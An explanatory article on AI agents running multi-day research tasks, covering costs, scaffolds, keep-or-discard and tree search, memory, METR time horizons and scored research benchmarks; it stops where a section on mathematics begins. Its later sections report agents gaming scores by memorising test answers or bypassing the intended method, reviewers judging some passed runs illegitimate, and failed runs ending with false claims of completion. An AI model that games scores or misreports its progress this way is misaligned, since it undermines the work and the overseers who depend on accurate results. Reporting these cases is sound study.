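# AI agents that carry out research tasks from short instructions, and the distance from first draft to finished result

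## What does it mean to give a research task to an agent?

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so that it can act, see the result and act again. A language model by itself takes in text, writes text and stops. It can write a request to open a file or start a program, but other software has to carry out the request and return the result to the model before it writes its next request. Willison (2025), in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, defines an agent as a system that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal", where the goal determines when the loop stops. People now use agents for research by giving them a page of instructions and limits on money and time, then coming back hours or days later to code, experimental results and a written paper.

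The scaffold is the software around the model. It supplies the tools (a command line, a web browser, a way to rent processors), keeps notes that outlast a single exchange, starts helper agents, and applies the rules for continuing or stopping. *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), a glossary from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, uses "scaffold" only for the instructions and tool descriptions given to the model, and "harness" for the program that runs the loop. Many developers use either word for everything except the model, and that broad sense is enough for following a research run. Two products that use the same model can perform quite differently because their scaffolds differ.

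OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) reports that by May 2026 about a quarter of sampled individual users of Codex, the company's coding agent, had made at least one request that would take a person more than eight hours. A language model made those time estimates, so they are rough. Agents don't always complete the tasks they are given, so researchers also measure an agent's time horizon, which is how long a task can be, in the time a skilled person would need, for the agent to complete it at a stated success rate, often 50%.

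### Tokens and budgets

Providers charge for model usage by the token, the unit in which a model reads and writes text. A token is about three-quarters of an English word, according to OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens*. The model receives input tokens and writes output tokens. The output includes "reasoning" tokens, the working that the model produces before its answer. Customers pay for these tokens even though they don't appear in the answer.

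The loop greatly affects the cost of running an agent. A model retains nothing between requests, as Anthropic explains in the documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, so the scaffold resends the whole conversation at every step, including each file the agent has read and the output of each command it has run. Anthropic's *Maximizing the value of your Claude Code sessions* gives the example of repairing one failing software test. The agent reads the test, reads the file under test, edits it, runs the tests and reports back. This takes five requests, each containing everything that came before. Providers reduce the cost of this repetition by caching. They store the processed form of the repeated beginning and charge a tenth of the input price, or less, to read it again. Output costs roughly five times as much as input, because the model has to produce it one token at a time.

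OpenAI gives the cost of a request as a sum of three products:

cost = (new input tokens × input rate) + (cached input tokens × cached rate) + (output tokens × output rate)

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists prices of $8 per million tokens for input, $0.20 for cached input and $40 for output. At those rates, a step in which an agent re-reads 50,000 cached tokens, reads 2,000 new ones and writes 500 costs a little under five cents, excluding a surcharge for storing the new tokens. A thousand such steps cost about $46. The actual cost rises as the conversation gets longer and as helper agents run their own conversations.

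Subscriptions replace these per-token prices with a monthly fee and a usage allowance, and can cost much less. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) describe leaving groups of agents to work for weeks on problems in optimisation theory and physical science. They paid $800 a month for four subscriptions, and estimate that the first four weeks of usage would have cost more than $15,000 at per-token prices.

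A budget is the set of limits on a run's model usage, computing time for experiments, and total hours. Any one can run out first. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave each of their agents $3,000 of model credit, further credit for renting GPUs (the processors that train and run models), and five days, which they later extended to six. Two agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent. A third, built on GPT-5.6 Sol, spent all $3,000 in just over two days and left nearly 100 hours unused.

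### The specification, and what a program can check

The specification is the written instructions that a person gives at the start. In the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, researchers with unpublished papers wrote their own research questions for the agents, with some background but no hints about promising approaches. In one specification, the task was to build a detector that raises an alarm when a model that makes predictions from tables of data has become materially less accurate on new, unlabelled data. The agent could choose any method, as long as it could show why the method depended on that kind of model.

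Gusev and Bernal Neira gave their agents a much less specific task. The agents received a scope, from one topic to an entire field, a collection of papers, access to software, and an instruction to keep making correct and useful progress. If the problem has a natural end, such as proving or refuting a conjecture, they advise stating a stopping rule. Otherwise, they advise telling the agent that there is no stopping point.

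The most important property of a specification is whether a program can judge the outcome. A task is verifiable if a program can score or check its result. MLE-bench, for instance, consists of 75 past data-science competitions, each with its own scoring rule. Other tests measure how quickly a small language model trains, or whether an agent can reproduce a published result from the original code. The agent tries something, reads the score and tries again. A research question is open-ended if no program can judge whether it has a good answer. Somebody has to pick the hypotheses, decide what evidence would settle them, and notice when an approach has failed and it is time to start over.

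Whether a task is verifiable or open-ended doesn't depend on how hard it is. A proof of a famous conjecture can be verifiable, because software can check proofs line by line, while a modest question about office documents can be open-ended. Most real projects include both kinds of work. Kirgis and colleagues concede that nobody knows how much of the work at leading AI companies depends on the open-ended part, and much of the disagreement about automated research is over that question.

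### One brief, from question to paper

Here is an invented specification of the open-ended sort:

> Companies often fine-tune small language models on their own documents, most of which are short. Find out whether fine-tuning on short documents makes a model worse at answering questions about long ones and, if it does, why. Use public data and open models with up to eight billion parameters. You have 72 hours, $500 of model usage and 200 GPU-hours. Return the code, the raw results and a paper of at most nine pages that a major machine learning conference would accept.

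(Fine-tuning a model means training it further on a smaller, specialised collection of text. A model's size is usually measured by counting its parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it.) A verifiable task on the same subject would be "Raise this model's score on this long-document test as far as you can in 72 hours."

The first stage is *choosing the question*, because the brief only partly specifies it, leaving "short", "long" and "worse" undefined. Suppose the agent defines short documents as those under 500 words and long ones as those over 10,000, and measures performance by the share of questions the model answers correctly. It could also have asked whether a fine-tuned model fails to find the relevant passage or finds it and misuses it, which might have made a better paper.

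The agent next finds and *reads* earlier work on fine-tuning and on long texts to learn what researchers already know, which test sets they trust and which comparisons a reviewer will expect.

*Designing* the experiment means deciding what to compare. If a model gets worse after fine-tuning on short documents, the cause may be the length of the documents or fine-tuning of any kind. To tell these apart, the agent needs a second model fine-tuned on the same amount of text in long documents. It also needs to train each model several times, because runs that differ only in their random starting point can give different scores.

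*Building* and *running* are the engineering part of the work. The agent writes programs that fetch the models, prepare the data, train and score. Then it rents GPUs, starts the jobs and restarts the ones that crash. Agents handle this well. In one run that Kirgis and colleagues describe, four rented machines kept crashing because a system directory was missing, and the agent found and fixed the fault without help.

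In *analysing*, the agent turns scores into a claim. If accuracy on long documents falls from 61% to 54%, for example, the agent has to work out whether the fall could be due to chance, whether it appears in every model, and what else might explain it. In *writing*, the agent turns the claim into a paper with graphs, references and a description of the method.

*Checking* comes last on the list, though good researchers do it throughout. It includes rerunning the code from scratch, tracing each number in the paper back to a log, and opening the cited papers to see whether they support the sentences that cite them. An agent can do some of this through self-review, in which it or a copy of it judges its output. Kirgis and colleagues used a helper agent for self-review that could see only the finished PDF and a conference review form.

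A person can intervene at any of these stages by supplying a correction, hint or decision. A careful account of a run lists every intervention. Kirgis and colleagues list three, none of which supplied a scientific idea: they repaired a fault in the scaffold, extended the deadline by a day, and asked for a more readable rewrite.

### What comes back

After 60 hours, say, the agent reports that it has finished and hands over a code repository, the logs of 40 training runs, and a typeset paper with four graphs and 18 references. According to the abstract, fine-tuning on short documents lowers accuracy on long ones by seven percentage points. This output is a first draft, meaning that it looks complete but no person has yet checked or repaired it. An expert might find the following still missing.

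- Real long documents. The agent made its own by pasting short articles together, so the result may not hold for contracts or manuals.
- Enough repetition. With two training runs per model, the seven-point fall could be noise in the smaller models.
- A fair comparison. The model that trained on long documents saw half as much text, which leaves length and quantity tangled together.
- An answer to "why". The paper offers a paragraph of speculation and no experiment that tests it.
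- The two closest earlier papers, without which a reader can't tell what is new.
- Any confirmation by a person that the scoring program marks answers correctly.
- A cut of half a page. The text runs on to a tenth page.

Several of these faults are modeled on real ones. Kirgis and colleagues' agents completed all the engineering but based their conclusions on hand-picked or synthetic data and on tests too small to support them. The agents' two papers cited 16 and 36 works, while the human researchers' papers on the same questions cited 52 and 69, and both agent papers exceeded a nine-page limit. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models, so the particular faults may be dated, but the list is still a fair guide to where to look for problems.

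A result is finished when a competent user, maintainer or expert in the field accepts it without further repair. Whether it is finished therefore depends on who judges it, because these people don't all check the same things.

| Who accepts the work | What they look at | What can slip through |
|---|---|---|
| A benchmark's scoring program | The score on a fixed measure | Anything the measure leaves out |
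| A software maintainer, who decides which changes enter a code project | Whether the change works, fits the project and will be easy to look after | A false research claim that the code was written to support |
| A peer reviewer | The main argument, its novelty and its clarity | Errors in data, code or details |
| An expert on the exact question | Whether the work advances a problem they know closely | A good approach unlike their own |

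The invented draft would fare differently with each of them. It might pass an automated check that tests only whether the code runs and reproduces the reported scores. A maintainer could take the data-preparation code and ignore the paper. A conference reviewer might accept or reject it, because NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, tells reviewers to examine the core arguments but doesn't expect them to verify every line. Someone who had spent months on long-document models would probably object to the pasted articles.

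Kirgis and colleagues applied this last standard by having the researchers who wrote each unpublished paper grade the agent's attempt at the same question. The researchers rejected both attempts. This standard is demanding but not neutral, because the graders knew that an AI had written the attempts and may have favored their own methods.

An agent's statement that it has finished is weak evidence that it has. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a 2026 benchmark of 97 complete scientific workflows, of which the best configurations finished 20. The benchmark's analysis of how runs ended covered one scaffold, in which three quarters of the failed runs ended with a message saying that the work was complete.

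An unchecked draft may still be good. Gusev and Bernal Neira's agents produced material for 45 potential papers within weeks, including 22 complete drafts. The two researchers have found no major scientific error in the part they have checked, but they expect a full review to take them months. Until someone completes that review, most of the papers remain first drafts, however many turn out to be right.

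Runs of this length are recent. In 2024 the AI Scientist, an early system that wrote whole papers, produced short machine learning papers from experiment templates that people had prepared. Its 2025 version did not need the templates. Kosmos, also from 2025, worked for twelve hours at a time on data and objectives that scientists supplied. In each investigation it read about 1,500 papers and wrote about 42,000 lines of code. In 2026 a computational physics system ran for six days without scientific input from a person and searched about 11,000 papers to produce one manuscript. That year, Kirgis and colleagues' agents also ran for six days in a general-purpose scaffold, and Gusev and Bernal Neira's agents ran for weeks using the coding agents that Anthropic and OpenAI sell to any subscriber.

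## How does an agent keep working for days from a page of instructions?

An agent can run for days if its instructions always give it something to do next and it saves its work outside the conversation. The best-known simple example is *autoresearch* (2026), a project released by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. A person starts an agent in the evening and comes back in the morning to a log of experiments and, with luck, a better language model.

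### Autoresearch

The project has three important files. The person writes the instructions in plain English in `program.md`. The agent edits `train.py`, which contains a small language model and its training procedure, and may change anything in it. The agent may not edit `prepare.py`, which prepares the data and calculates the score, because otherwise it could improve the score by changing the calculation.

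Each trial trains the model for exactly five minutes on one GPU. The score is "validation bits per byte", the average number of bits the trained model needs to encode each byte of text that it did not train on. A model that predicts text well needs fewer bits, so lower is better. The fixed time keeps trials comparable when the agent changes the size of the model, and counting bytes keeps them comparable when it changes how the model splits text into tokens. But people with different GPUs can't compare scores, because a faster GPU fits more training into five minutes.

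The agent then follows this loop:

```
read program.md
train once with train.py unchanged; best = its score
repeat until a person stops the run:
    think of a change to train.py
    make the change and commit it
    train for five minutes and read the score
    if score < best:
        keep the change; best = score
    else:
        go back to the previous train.py
```

Committing a change saves that version of the code in Git, a program that can restore it later. The instructions forbid the agent from stopping to ask whether to continue. Verdent, a company that sells coding tools, quotes the reason in `program.md`: "The human might be asleep".

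At five minutes per trial, an agent can run about 12 trials an hour, or 100 in a night. Karpathy left his agent running for about two days, in which it tried around 700 changes and found about 20 that helped. According to Fortune (2026), the same 20 changes made a larger model train 11% faster. gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026) reports the underlying drop, from 2.02 hours to 1.80, in the time needed to train a model to the level of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. Karpathy had already tuned that model carefully by hand. About 97% of the agent's ideas failed, but the run was still worthwhile because each failure took five minutes on one GPU and none of his time.

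The same loop works on any task that a script can score quickly. In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026), an agent started from an empty program and built a text-alignment algorithm for recitations of the Quran. The algorithm did about ten times better on unseen data than a program people had refined for months, and has replaced that program in a working application. An open-ended question has no such score for the "if" line to test.

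### Why keep-or-discard gets stuck

Computer scientists call this rule greedy hill-climbing. The agent tries a change to its current solution, keeps the change if it improves the result, and otherwise discards it, even if the change could have led to a better solution later.

Suppose that the agent is considering two changes to a model. One increases its depth from 8 layers to 12. The other lowers the learning rate, which controls how much each training step adjusts the model. These invented scores, in bits per byte, show all four combinations:

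| | High learning rate | Low learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| 8 layers | 0.998 (start) | 1.003 |
| 12 layers | 1.006 | 0.985 |

The agent starts with a score of 0.998, where lower is better. It tries 12 layers, gets 1.006 because the deeper model is unstable at the high learning rate, and discards the change. It then tries the low learning rate on the shallow model, gets 1.003 because that model learns too slowly, and discards that change too. The agent has now recorded both changes as failures and stays at 0.998, although making them together would give 0.985.

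Autoresearch allows an agent to make two changes at once, and a good model might guess that a particular pair would work well together. But the agent can't test every combination. With 20 possible changes, trying each alone takes an hour and 40 minutes. Trying all 190 pairs takes almost 16 hours, and trying all 1,140 groups of three takes almost four days.

### Searching a tree of experiments

Best-first tree search avoids this trap by saving the versions that did worse. Each version becomes a node in a tree, with the versions made from it as branches. The scaffold repeatedly picks the most promising node that it has not yet built on, even if that node scores worse than the best version so far. In the example, the search tries both changes and saves both results. It then has no single changes to the starting version left to try, so it takes the better of the two failures, which scored 1.003,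 adds four layers and reaches 0.985. However, many trials go into versions that never become any good.

*Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (Jin, Hu and colleagues, 2026) traces the method in research agents to AIDE and the second AI Scientist, both from 2025. AIDE searched over versions of a program, and the second AI Scientist searched over research plans and experiments. The paper's own system, Arbor, keeps a tree of hypotheses, with broad ideas near the root and specific changes at the tips.

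One agent, the coordinator, runs throughout. It reads the tree, picks an idea, writes several more specific hypotheses under it and starts a helper agent to test each one. Each helper works in its own copy of the code. It may fix its own bugs but may not change the hypothesis, because its score would then not measure the idea the coordinator wanted to test. It returns the score, an account of what happened and a lesson. The coordinator attaches the lesson to that node, revises the summaries of the broader ideas above it and abandons any branch that the evidence rules out. Finally, it runs the best new version on a separate test that the helpers don't use, and adopts it only if it wins there too. This process is looser than textbook best-first search, since the coordinator can choose a hypothesis with poor prospects if its failure would settle a question.

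In one run, Arbor had to improve a program that answers difficult questions by searching the web. Its first experiments showed that checking answers more strictly helped. Later ones showed that a checker could rarely recover an answer the search had never found, so the coordinator turned to collecting more evidence. The final design, which runs several independent searches and pools their candidate answers and evidence, raised accuracy from 45% to 68%. Claude Code, using the same model in a single line of work for the same 48 hours, reached 53%.

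On autoresearch itself, the tree made little difference. Arbor lowered the score from 1.098 to 1.028, and Claude Code lowered it to 1.033, 93% of Arbor's improvement. Even that small difference may overstate Arbor's advantage, because its final score comes from the same test it uses to decide which versions to adopt. Perhaps most of the available gains in autoresearch come from small changes that add up, as Karpathy's 20 did, and greedy search is good at finding those.

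Jin and colleagues also tested Arbor with and without some of its parts on MLE-Bench Lite, which consists of 22 of MLE-bench's data-science competitions. The complete system did well enough for a medal in 82% of them. When a flat list of experiments replaced the tree, the figure fell to 64%. When they kept the tree but stopped Arbor from passing lessons up it, the figure was 55%. The last two results differ by only two competitions, so their order may be due to chance, but both are far below the complete system's. Evidently, a record of past experiments isn't much use unless the agent also works out what they mean.

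### Remembering more than the context window holds

A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. Over several days, the conversation that the scaffold keeps resending grows too long to fit. Most scaffolds then use compaction, in which the model writes a summary of the earlier conversation and the scaffold sends the summary in place of the original. This lets the agent continue, but the summary leaves out details that seemed unimportant when the model wrote it, and the agent may need one of them two days later to explain a failure.

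Autoresearch does little about this. As *RoboPhD* (2026) describes it, the agent works in a single continuous session. Git keeps the successful versions of the code, and the agent sends the output of each training run to a file and reads only the few lines it needs, which keeps thousands of lines of progress messages out of its context window. *Large Discovery Models* (2026) describes a version of the loop that saves more. For each phase, the agent records its hypothesis, what succeeded, what failed and what it now thinks is holding the model back, and carries these notes into the next phase.

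Helper agents also save space in the main agent's context by keeping their reading and debugging out of it. A helper starts with an empty conversation, reads the files its job requires, and returns a short report. But the report leaves out details that the next helper may need.

*Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research* (Chen, Chen et al., 2026) describes AiScientist, a system designed around this problem and unrelated to the AI Scientist. A lead agent decides which part of the project needs attention and calls a specialist to read the research paper, set priorities, write code or run experiments. The lead agent sees only short summaries and a map of the shared files, where the specialists write the details. A specialist called later starts with the map and opens the files it needs. A specialist debugging a poor result on the second day can therefore read the first day's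 error logs directly instead of relying on a summary.

The rules for changing a file depend on its purpose. Agents can add to experiment logs but can't alter earlier entries. They can revise plans and analyses, but the older versions are saved. They can overwrite temporary notes about current work.

In one run, AiScientist spent 23 hours on a competition to detect insulting comments. It completed 74 rounds of experiments without human help and improved its best result 18 times. The score, which measures how reliably a program ranks insults above harmless comments, rose from 0.903 to 0.982 out of a possible 1.

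Chen and colleagues then took away the shared files. On MLE-Bench Lite, the share of competitions with a medal-worthy result fell from 82% to 50%. On PaperBench, where agents reproduce published machine learning papers from scratch, the average score fell by 6.4 points from about 34. Without shared files, the agents still submitted valid competition entries and won about as many bronze medals, but they lost the silver and gold ones. This suggests that an agent can produce a first working version without much memory but needs it for the many rounds of improvement that follow. In its better PaperBench runs, the complete system spent a smaller share of its effort on experiments and a larger share on checking results than in its worse runs.

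### Ten weeks of architecture research

Most of these runs last a day or two. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (Safdar and Saadeldin, 2026) follows one agent for about ten weeks. The agent's task was to improve an image-recognition network with an unusual design, and the standard published recipes were little help. It used a keep-or-discard loop like Karpathy's, ran one experiment at a time, and tested about 100 hypotheses using 2,400 GPU-hours.

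For about 90% of those ten weeks, the agent's jobs were training or waiting in a queue. The agent ended its turn after submitting each job, and a small program restarted it when the job finished, so it used no tokens while it waited. The agents in *Athanor* (2026), a system for training existing models further, set up similar programs themselves. Twelve hours into one run, such a program restarted an agent because a test result had appeared in its training log. The result showed that the model still repeated itself as often as before, so the agent read the training software's code, wrote a replacement for one part and then trained with it.

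Safdar and Saadeldin's agent kept a research log. Before each experiment it wrote down its reasons, the exact change and the expected cost, and afterwards added the result and an interpretation. When the researchers briefly dropped this fixed format to save tokens, the agent made worse decisions. Later the log became too long for the agent to use effectively, so they had it write a shorter document of general findings, which it read along with the log at the start of each session.

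The agent began with CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images, on which the original network was 69.67% accurate.

| Experiments | Changes kept | Accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|
| First 6 | 4 | 92.52% |
| Next 7 | 5 | 94.11% |
| Next 29 | 6 | 95.10% |
| Next 21, with a wider range of actions | 8 | 96.59% |

The first change, which added a standard component that the network lacked, raised accuracy to 91.08% and accounts for about 80% of the total improvement. In the 29 experiments of the third row, the agent continued to adjust settings, and the six changes it kept added less than one percentage point in total. Some of those changes may not have been improvements. One raised accuracy by 0.01 percentage points, which is one image in CIFAR-10's usual test set of 10,000, and the researchers didn't repeat every successful experiment to check whether the gain was real.

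Safdar and Saadeldin then gave the agent access to research papers and other people's code. They also allowed it to change the network's code as well as its settings, and required it to cite an earlier result for each hypothesis or label the hypothesis as its own extrapolation. The share of experiments that changed code rose from 5% to 76%. The average successful change was about as small as on the plateau, but the success rate rose from 21% to 38%, and accuracy rose about twice as fast per experiment. Because the researchers made all these changes together, it is unclear which mattered most. Karpathy saw something similar when he edited `program.md` to tell his agent to look for ideas in a related project. The agent found new components as well as new settings, and the training time fell again, from 1.80 hours to 1.65.

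Safdar and Saadeldin mostly attribute the agent's apparent caution to the rule that it must build on the current best version and discard everything else. They call this rule "isomorphic to greedy hill-climbing", meaning that it has the same structure. Any agent that follows it will look cautious. But the rule doesn't explain why, after a bold idea failed, the agent went back to small changes for several turns, even when its instructions allowed another bold attempt.

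In the last phase, on the much larger ImageNet collection, the agent kept two of 18 changes and raised accuracy from 77.65% to 77.91%. After the second success, it tried five variations of the same component, and all of them failed. Its notes from this period included the instruction to "pivot to a fundamentally different operator family", but on the next turn it proposed another variation. A better search rule might only partly fix this failure to act on a problem the agent had already noticed.

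The agent also applied old conclusions to new conditions. It had found on CIFAR-10 that blending training images hurt accuracy. Blending helped on a harder dataset with a larger network, but the agent rechecked its old settings only after the researchers told it to.

The agent made every choice about what to test, but the researchers supervised the run. They decided when to move to harder data, rewrote the instructions several times and spent one to two hours a day watching for trouble during active periods. Early on, the agent mistook queued jobs for running ones and twice tried to train a model on a shared computer meant only for logging in. This was one agent working on one problem, and another run might have found a different route or stalled somewhere else.

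### How much the scaffold contributes

Safdar and Saadeldin conclude that the workflow mattered at least as much as the agent's ability, but they tested only one workflow and one model. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared multiple workflows and models in *Beyond Final Scores*. They ran seven models three times each on 36 tasks, such as speeding up software or training a better model, with time limits of 2 to 12 hours. A program scored each result from 0 to 1 by comparing it with the starting version and an expert's solution.

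For three of the models, Li and colleagues also compared general-purpose scaffolds: Claude Code, the open-source OpenCode, and the scaffold made by the model's own developer. Changing the scaffold moved a model's best result out of three by at most 0.035. It affected reliability more. Kimi-K2.7-Code, for example, averaged 0.055 higher in its own developer's scaffold than in Claude Code. The choice of model mattered more than the scaffold, with average scores differing by 0.237 between the strongest and weakest of the seven models. The three models ranked in the same order in every scaffold.

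This is compatible with the large drop when Chen and colleagues removed AiScientist's shared files, because the comparisons differ. General-purpose scaffolds already compress long conversations, return error messages to the model and help it keep track of tasks. Exchanging one for another keeps most of these functions, so it is a much smaller change than taking away an agent's memory.

Li and colleagues also tested memory directly. About halfway through a run, they copied the agent and erased the copy's conversation, notes and code comments, leaving only the code itself. Then they compared the next version each agent produced. For six of the seven models, the agent with its memory intact scored higher by an average of 0.036 to 0.145, and weaker models tended to benefit more. The seventh did very slightly worse with its memory. Notes can do harm when they preserve a wrong conclusion, because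 the agent then avoids an approach that would have worked or keeps refining one that won't.

A scaffold can also help an agent that has stopped improving. Li and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 study another model's runs on three tasks and revise the scaffold's instructions and automatic checks over four rounds. The revised scaffold included instructions to work out what the scoring program rewards, to save the best version and restore it before finishing, and to try a larger change when progress stalled. After every five commits, it prompted the agent to consider whether it was stuck. In one run, the agent responded by rewriting its Python program in C, a faster language, and its score rose from about 0.37 to 0.68. The revised scaffold raised average scores by 0.12 on the three tasks used to develop it and by 0.06 on other tasks of the same kind. It made no clear difference on different kinds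 of task.

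## How far do agents get when a machine can check the result?

The most widely quoted measure of what agents can do on verifiable tasks is the time horizon. Kwa, Bloom and colleagues at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). It measures how hard a task an agent can complete by how long the task would take a person. People often misread it as how long an agent can work by itself, but agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than a person would.

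### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's collection has about 230 tasks from about 80 families, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). Most of the tasks are in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. Each is self-contained, and a program can check whether an attempt succeeded.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR measures the length of a task. METR pays professionals, who have about five years of experience on average, to do the task as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agents. The task's length is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeeded. (The geometric mean of two hours and eight hours is four hours, while the ordinary average is five, so one slow person has less influence.) Where METR has no reliable times, it uses an expert's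 estimate or the time a tester took.

An agent then attempts each task six times, and reviewers look for successes that it got by cheating. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that here falls as tasks get longer. It can be written as:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t / H)^b)

In this formula, p(t) is the agent's chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, H is the 50% time horizon (the value of t at which that chance is one half), and b sets how steeply the curve falls.

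METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 put the best public models at a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about an hour and a half, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. These two points are enough to draw the whole curve, with H = 12 hours and b = 2/3:

| Time the task takes a person | Predicted chance of success |
|---|---|
| 44 seconds | 99% |
| 1.5 hours | 80% |
| 4 hours | 68% |
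| 12 hours | 50% |
| 24 hours | 39% |
| 96 hours | 20% |

Someone who needs an agent to succeed four times out of five should therefore give it tasks about an eighth as long as its headline time horizon. The first row is only an extrapolation. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could change the result.

A 50% chance is also an average over tasks that differ a lot. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Rerunning the agent after a failure would help only with the mixed third.

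### The latest values, and how far to trust them

By spring 2026, the best models were close to the top of METR's scale. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated 50% horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is wide because few tasks were still hard enough to tell strong models apart. The collection had 19 software tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, and the model solved 14 of them at least some of the time. In May, METR added a warning to its chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

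The human times for the longest tasks are also weakly supported, since only five of the 31 long tasks in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) have times measured on people. Cheating is another problem. Metavert reports that, on tasks longer than eight hours, METR's reviewers judged at least 16% of the runs that the scoring programs had passed to be illegitimate.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November update, uses much longer tasks. Citing The Information, Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) reports the result for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which can complete tasks that take a person about a working week. The horizon of the best models has been doubling about every 3.6 months. In January, Cotra had guessed that the horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with only a one-in-five chance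 of exceeding about 40 hours. But most of the human times behind the new figure are estimates, so "a working week" is a rough indication of scale.

The growth rate is more certain than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a consistent error in the human times, as large as the usual difference between two people, would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR's average also leaves out people who tried a task and failed. Accounting for them makes tasks look longer and raises the horizons by 28% to 47%.

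Multiplying task length by the same factor may not always add the same amount of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped METR's assumption that difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes a human. In data on 26 models, difficulty barely rose between two-minute and 30-minute tasks, then climbed again. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

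A 40-hour horizon doesn't mean that an agent can replace a week of an expert's work. METR notes that the people it times know nothing about the project in advance, so they are more like new hires than experienced staff and probably take longer than someone who does the same work every day. Most jobs also involve other people and goals that no program can score.

The gap between agents' results on METR's tasks and on tasks inside companies may be very large. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimates based on METR's chart with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own internal tasks. At an 80% success rate, he found horizons of around 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The estimates based on METR's chart were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. He derived the METR-based estimates from a general index of model ability, so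 the ratios depend partly on that conversion. Even if they are several times too high, success on METR's tasks is a poor guide to how long a task an employee can safely hand over.

### Scored research tasks

METR's tasks specify what an agent must produce. Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026), in *ResearchGym*, set tasks in which a program scores the result but the agent has to find the method. They started with 1,387 papers that major conferences had singled out in 2025 and narrowed them to five, on subjects such as searching images with text and splitting materials-science text into tokens. They removed each paper's new method from its code but left the data, the scoring program and the baselines, which are the older methods used for comparison. The agent had to invent a method that beat the baselines. In the materials-science task, for example, it had 12 hours and $10 of model usage.

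An agent built on GPT-5 tried each of the five tasks three times. It beat the baselines in one of the 15 runs, by 11.5%. On average it completed only 26.5% of the sub-tasks, most of which apply the method to another dataset or setting. Its results stopped improving after about nine hours. It often gave up on slow experiments too early, put too much faith in weak ideas and lost track of jobs it was running in parallel.

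The one successful run also beat the paper's own method, which had earned a spotlight at ICML, a leading machine learning conference. Because a program scores the runs automatically, anyone who wanted only the best answer to that problem could run the agent three times and keep the highest-scoring result. This would not have helped on the other four problems, where no run succeeded.

Garikaparthi and colleagues also tested Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.5 and Codex with GPT-5.2, which likewise did well occasionally but not reliably. All three models date from 2025, so the one-in-15 figure comes from agents that are now several generations old.

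A more recent test had better results. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) gave four agents published baselines from 20 scientific benchmarks and measured how much each agent improved them. All four improved the baselines on average. Claude Opus 4.6 had the largest average gain, 10.4%, but most of it came from three benchmarks, including a 64.4% gain on one. On the other 17, its average gain was a little under 5%. The smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged almost as much overall, 9.6%, and was the best agent on more of the benchmarks. These tasks differ from ResearchGym's, so the better results may not be due entirely to newer models.

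Agents have done better still on a problem in AI safety. Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, asked nine agents built on Claude Opus 4.6 to find ways of training a strong model when the only teacher is a weaker model that makes mistakes. The score was the share of the performance gap that a method recovered:

recovered gap = (student's score − teacher's score) / (best possible student's score − teacher's score)

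A method scores 0 if the strong student model does no better than its teacher, and 1 if the student does as well as it would after training on correct answers. Two human researchers spent seven days tuning existing methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 after about 800 hours of combined running time.

On data the agents had not used, the winning method also recovered 0.94 of the gap in mathematics and 0.47 in coding. But when the researchers tried it at full scale on Claude Sonnet 4, they found no statistically significant improvement.

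Some of Wen and colleagues' agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem. In the mathematics task, one noticed that the most common answer to a question was usually right, and told the student to choose that answer and ignore the teacher. *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* reports similar behaviour in a task on Quran recitations. In each of its three runs, either Claude Code or Codex lowered its error score by memorising the answers to between 19 and 41 of the test items. The other agent kept its program simple, although the score didn't reward simplicity. The memorising mostly stopped when the experimenters announced that they would test the programs on unseen data.

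Agents can also follow a scoring rule too literally. In *Applying an Agentic Coding Tool for Improving Published Algorithm Implementations* (2026), the instructions told Claude Code to stop as soon as it beat the published result, and it stopped even when the improvement was marginal. The instructions also left out the integrity checks that a careful researcher would routinely make.

### Mathematics

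A machine-checked proof is harder to game than a score. A proof assistant such as Lean is a program that checks proofs written in a formal language. The author writes the definitions, the statement to be proved and a chain of steps. Lean accepts the proof only if each step follows from the ones before it, so a wrong sign or a missing case makes the check fail.

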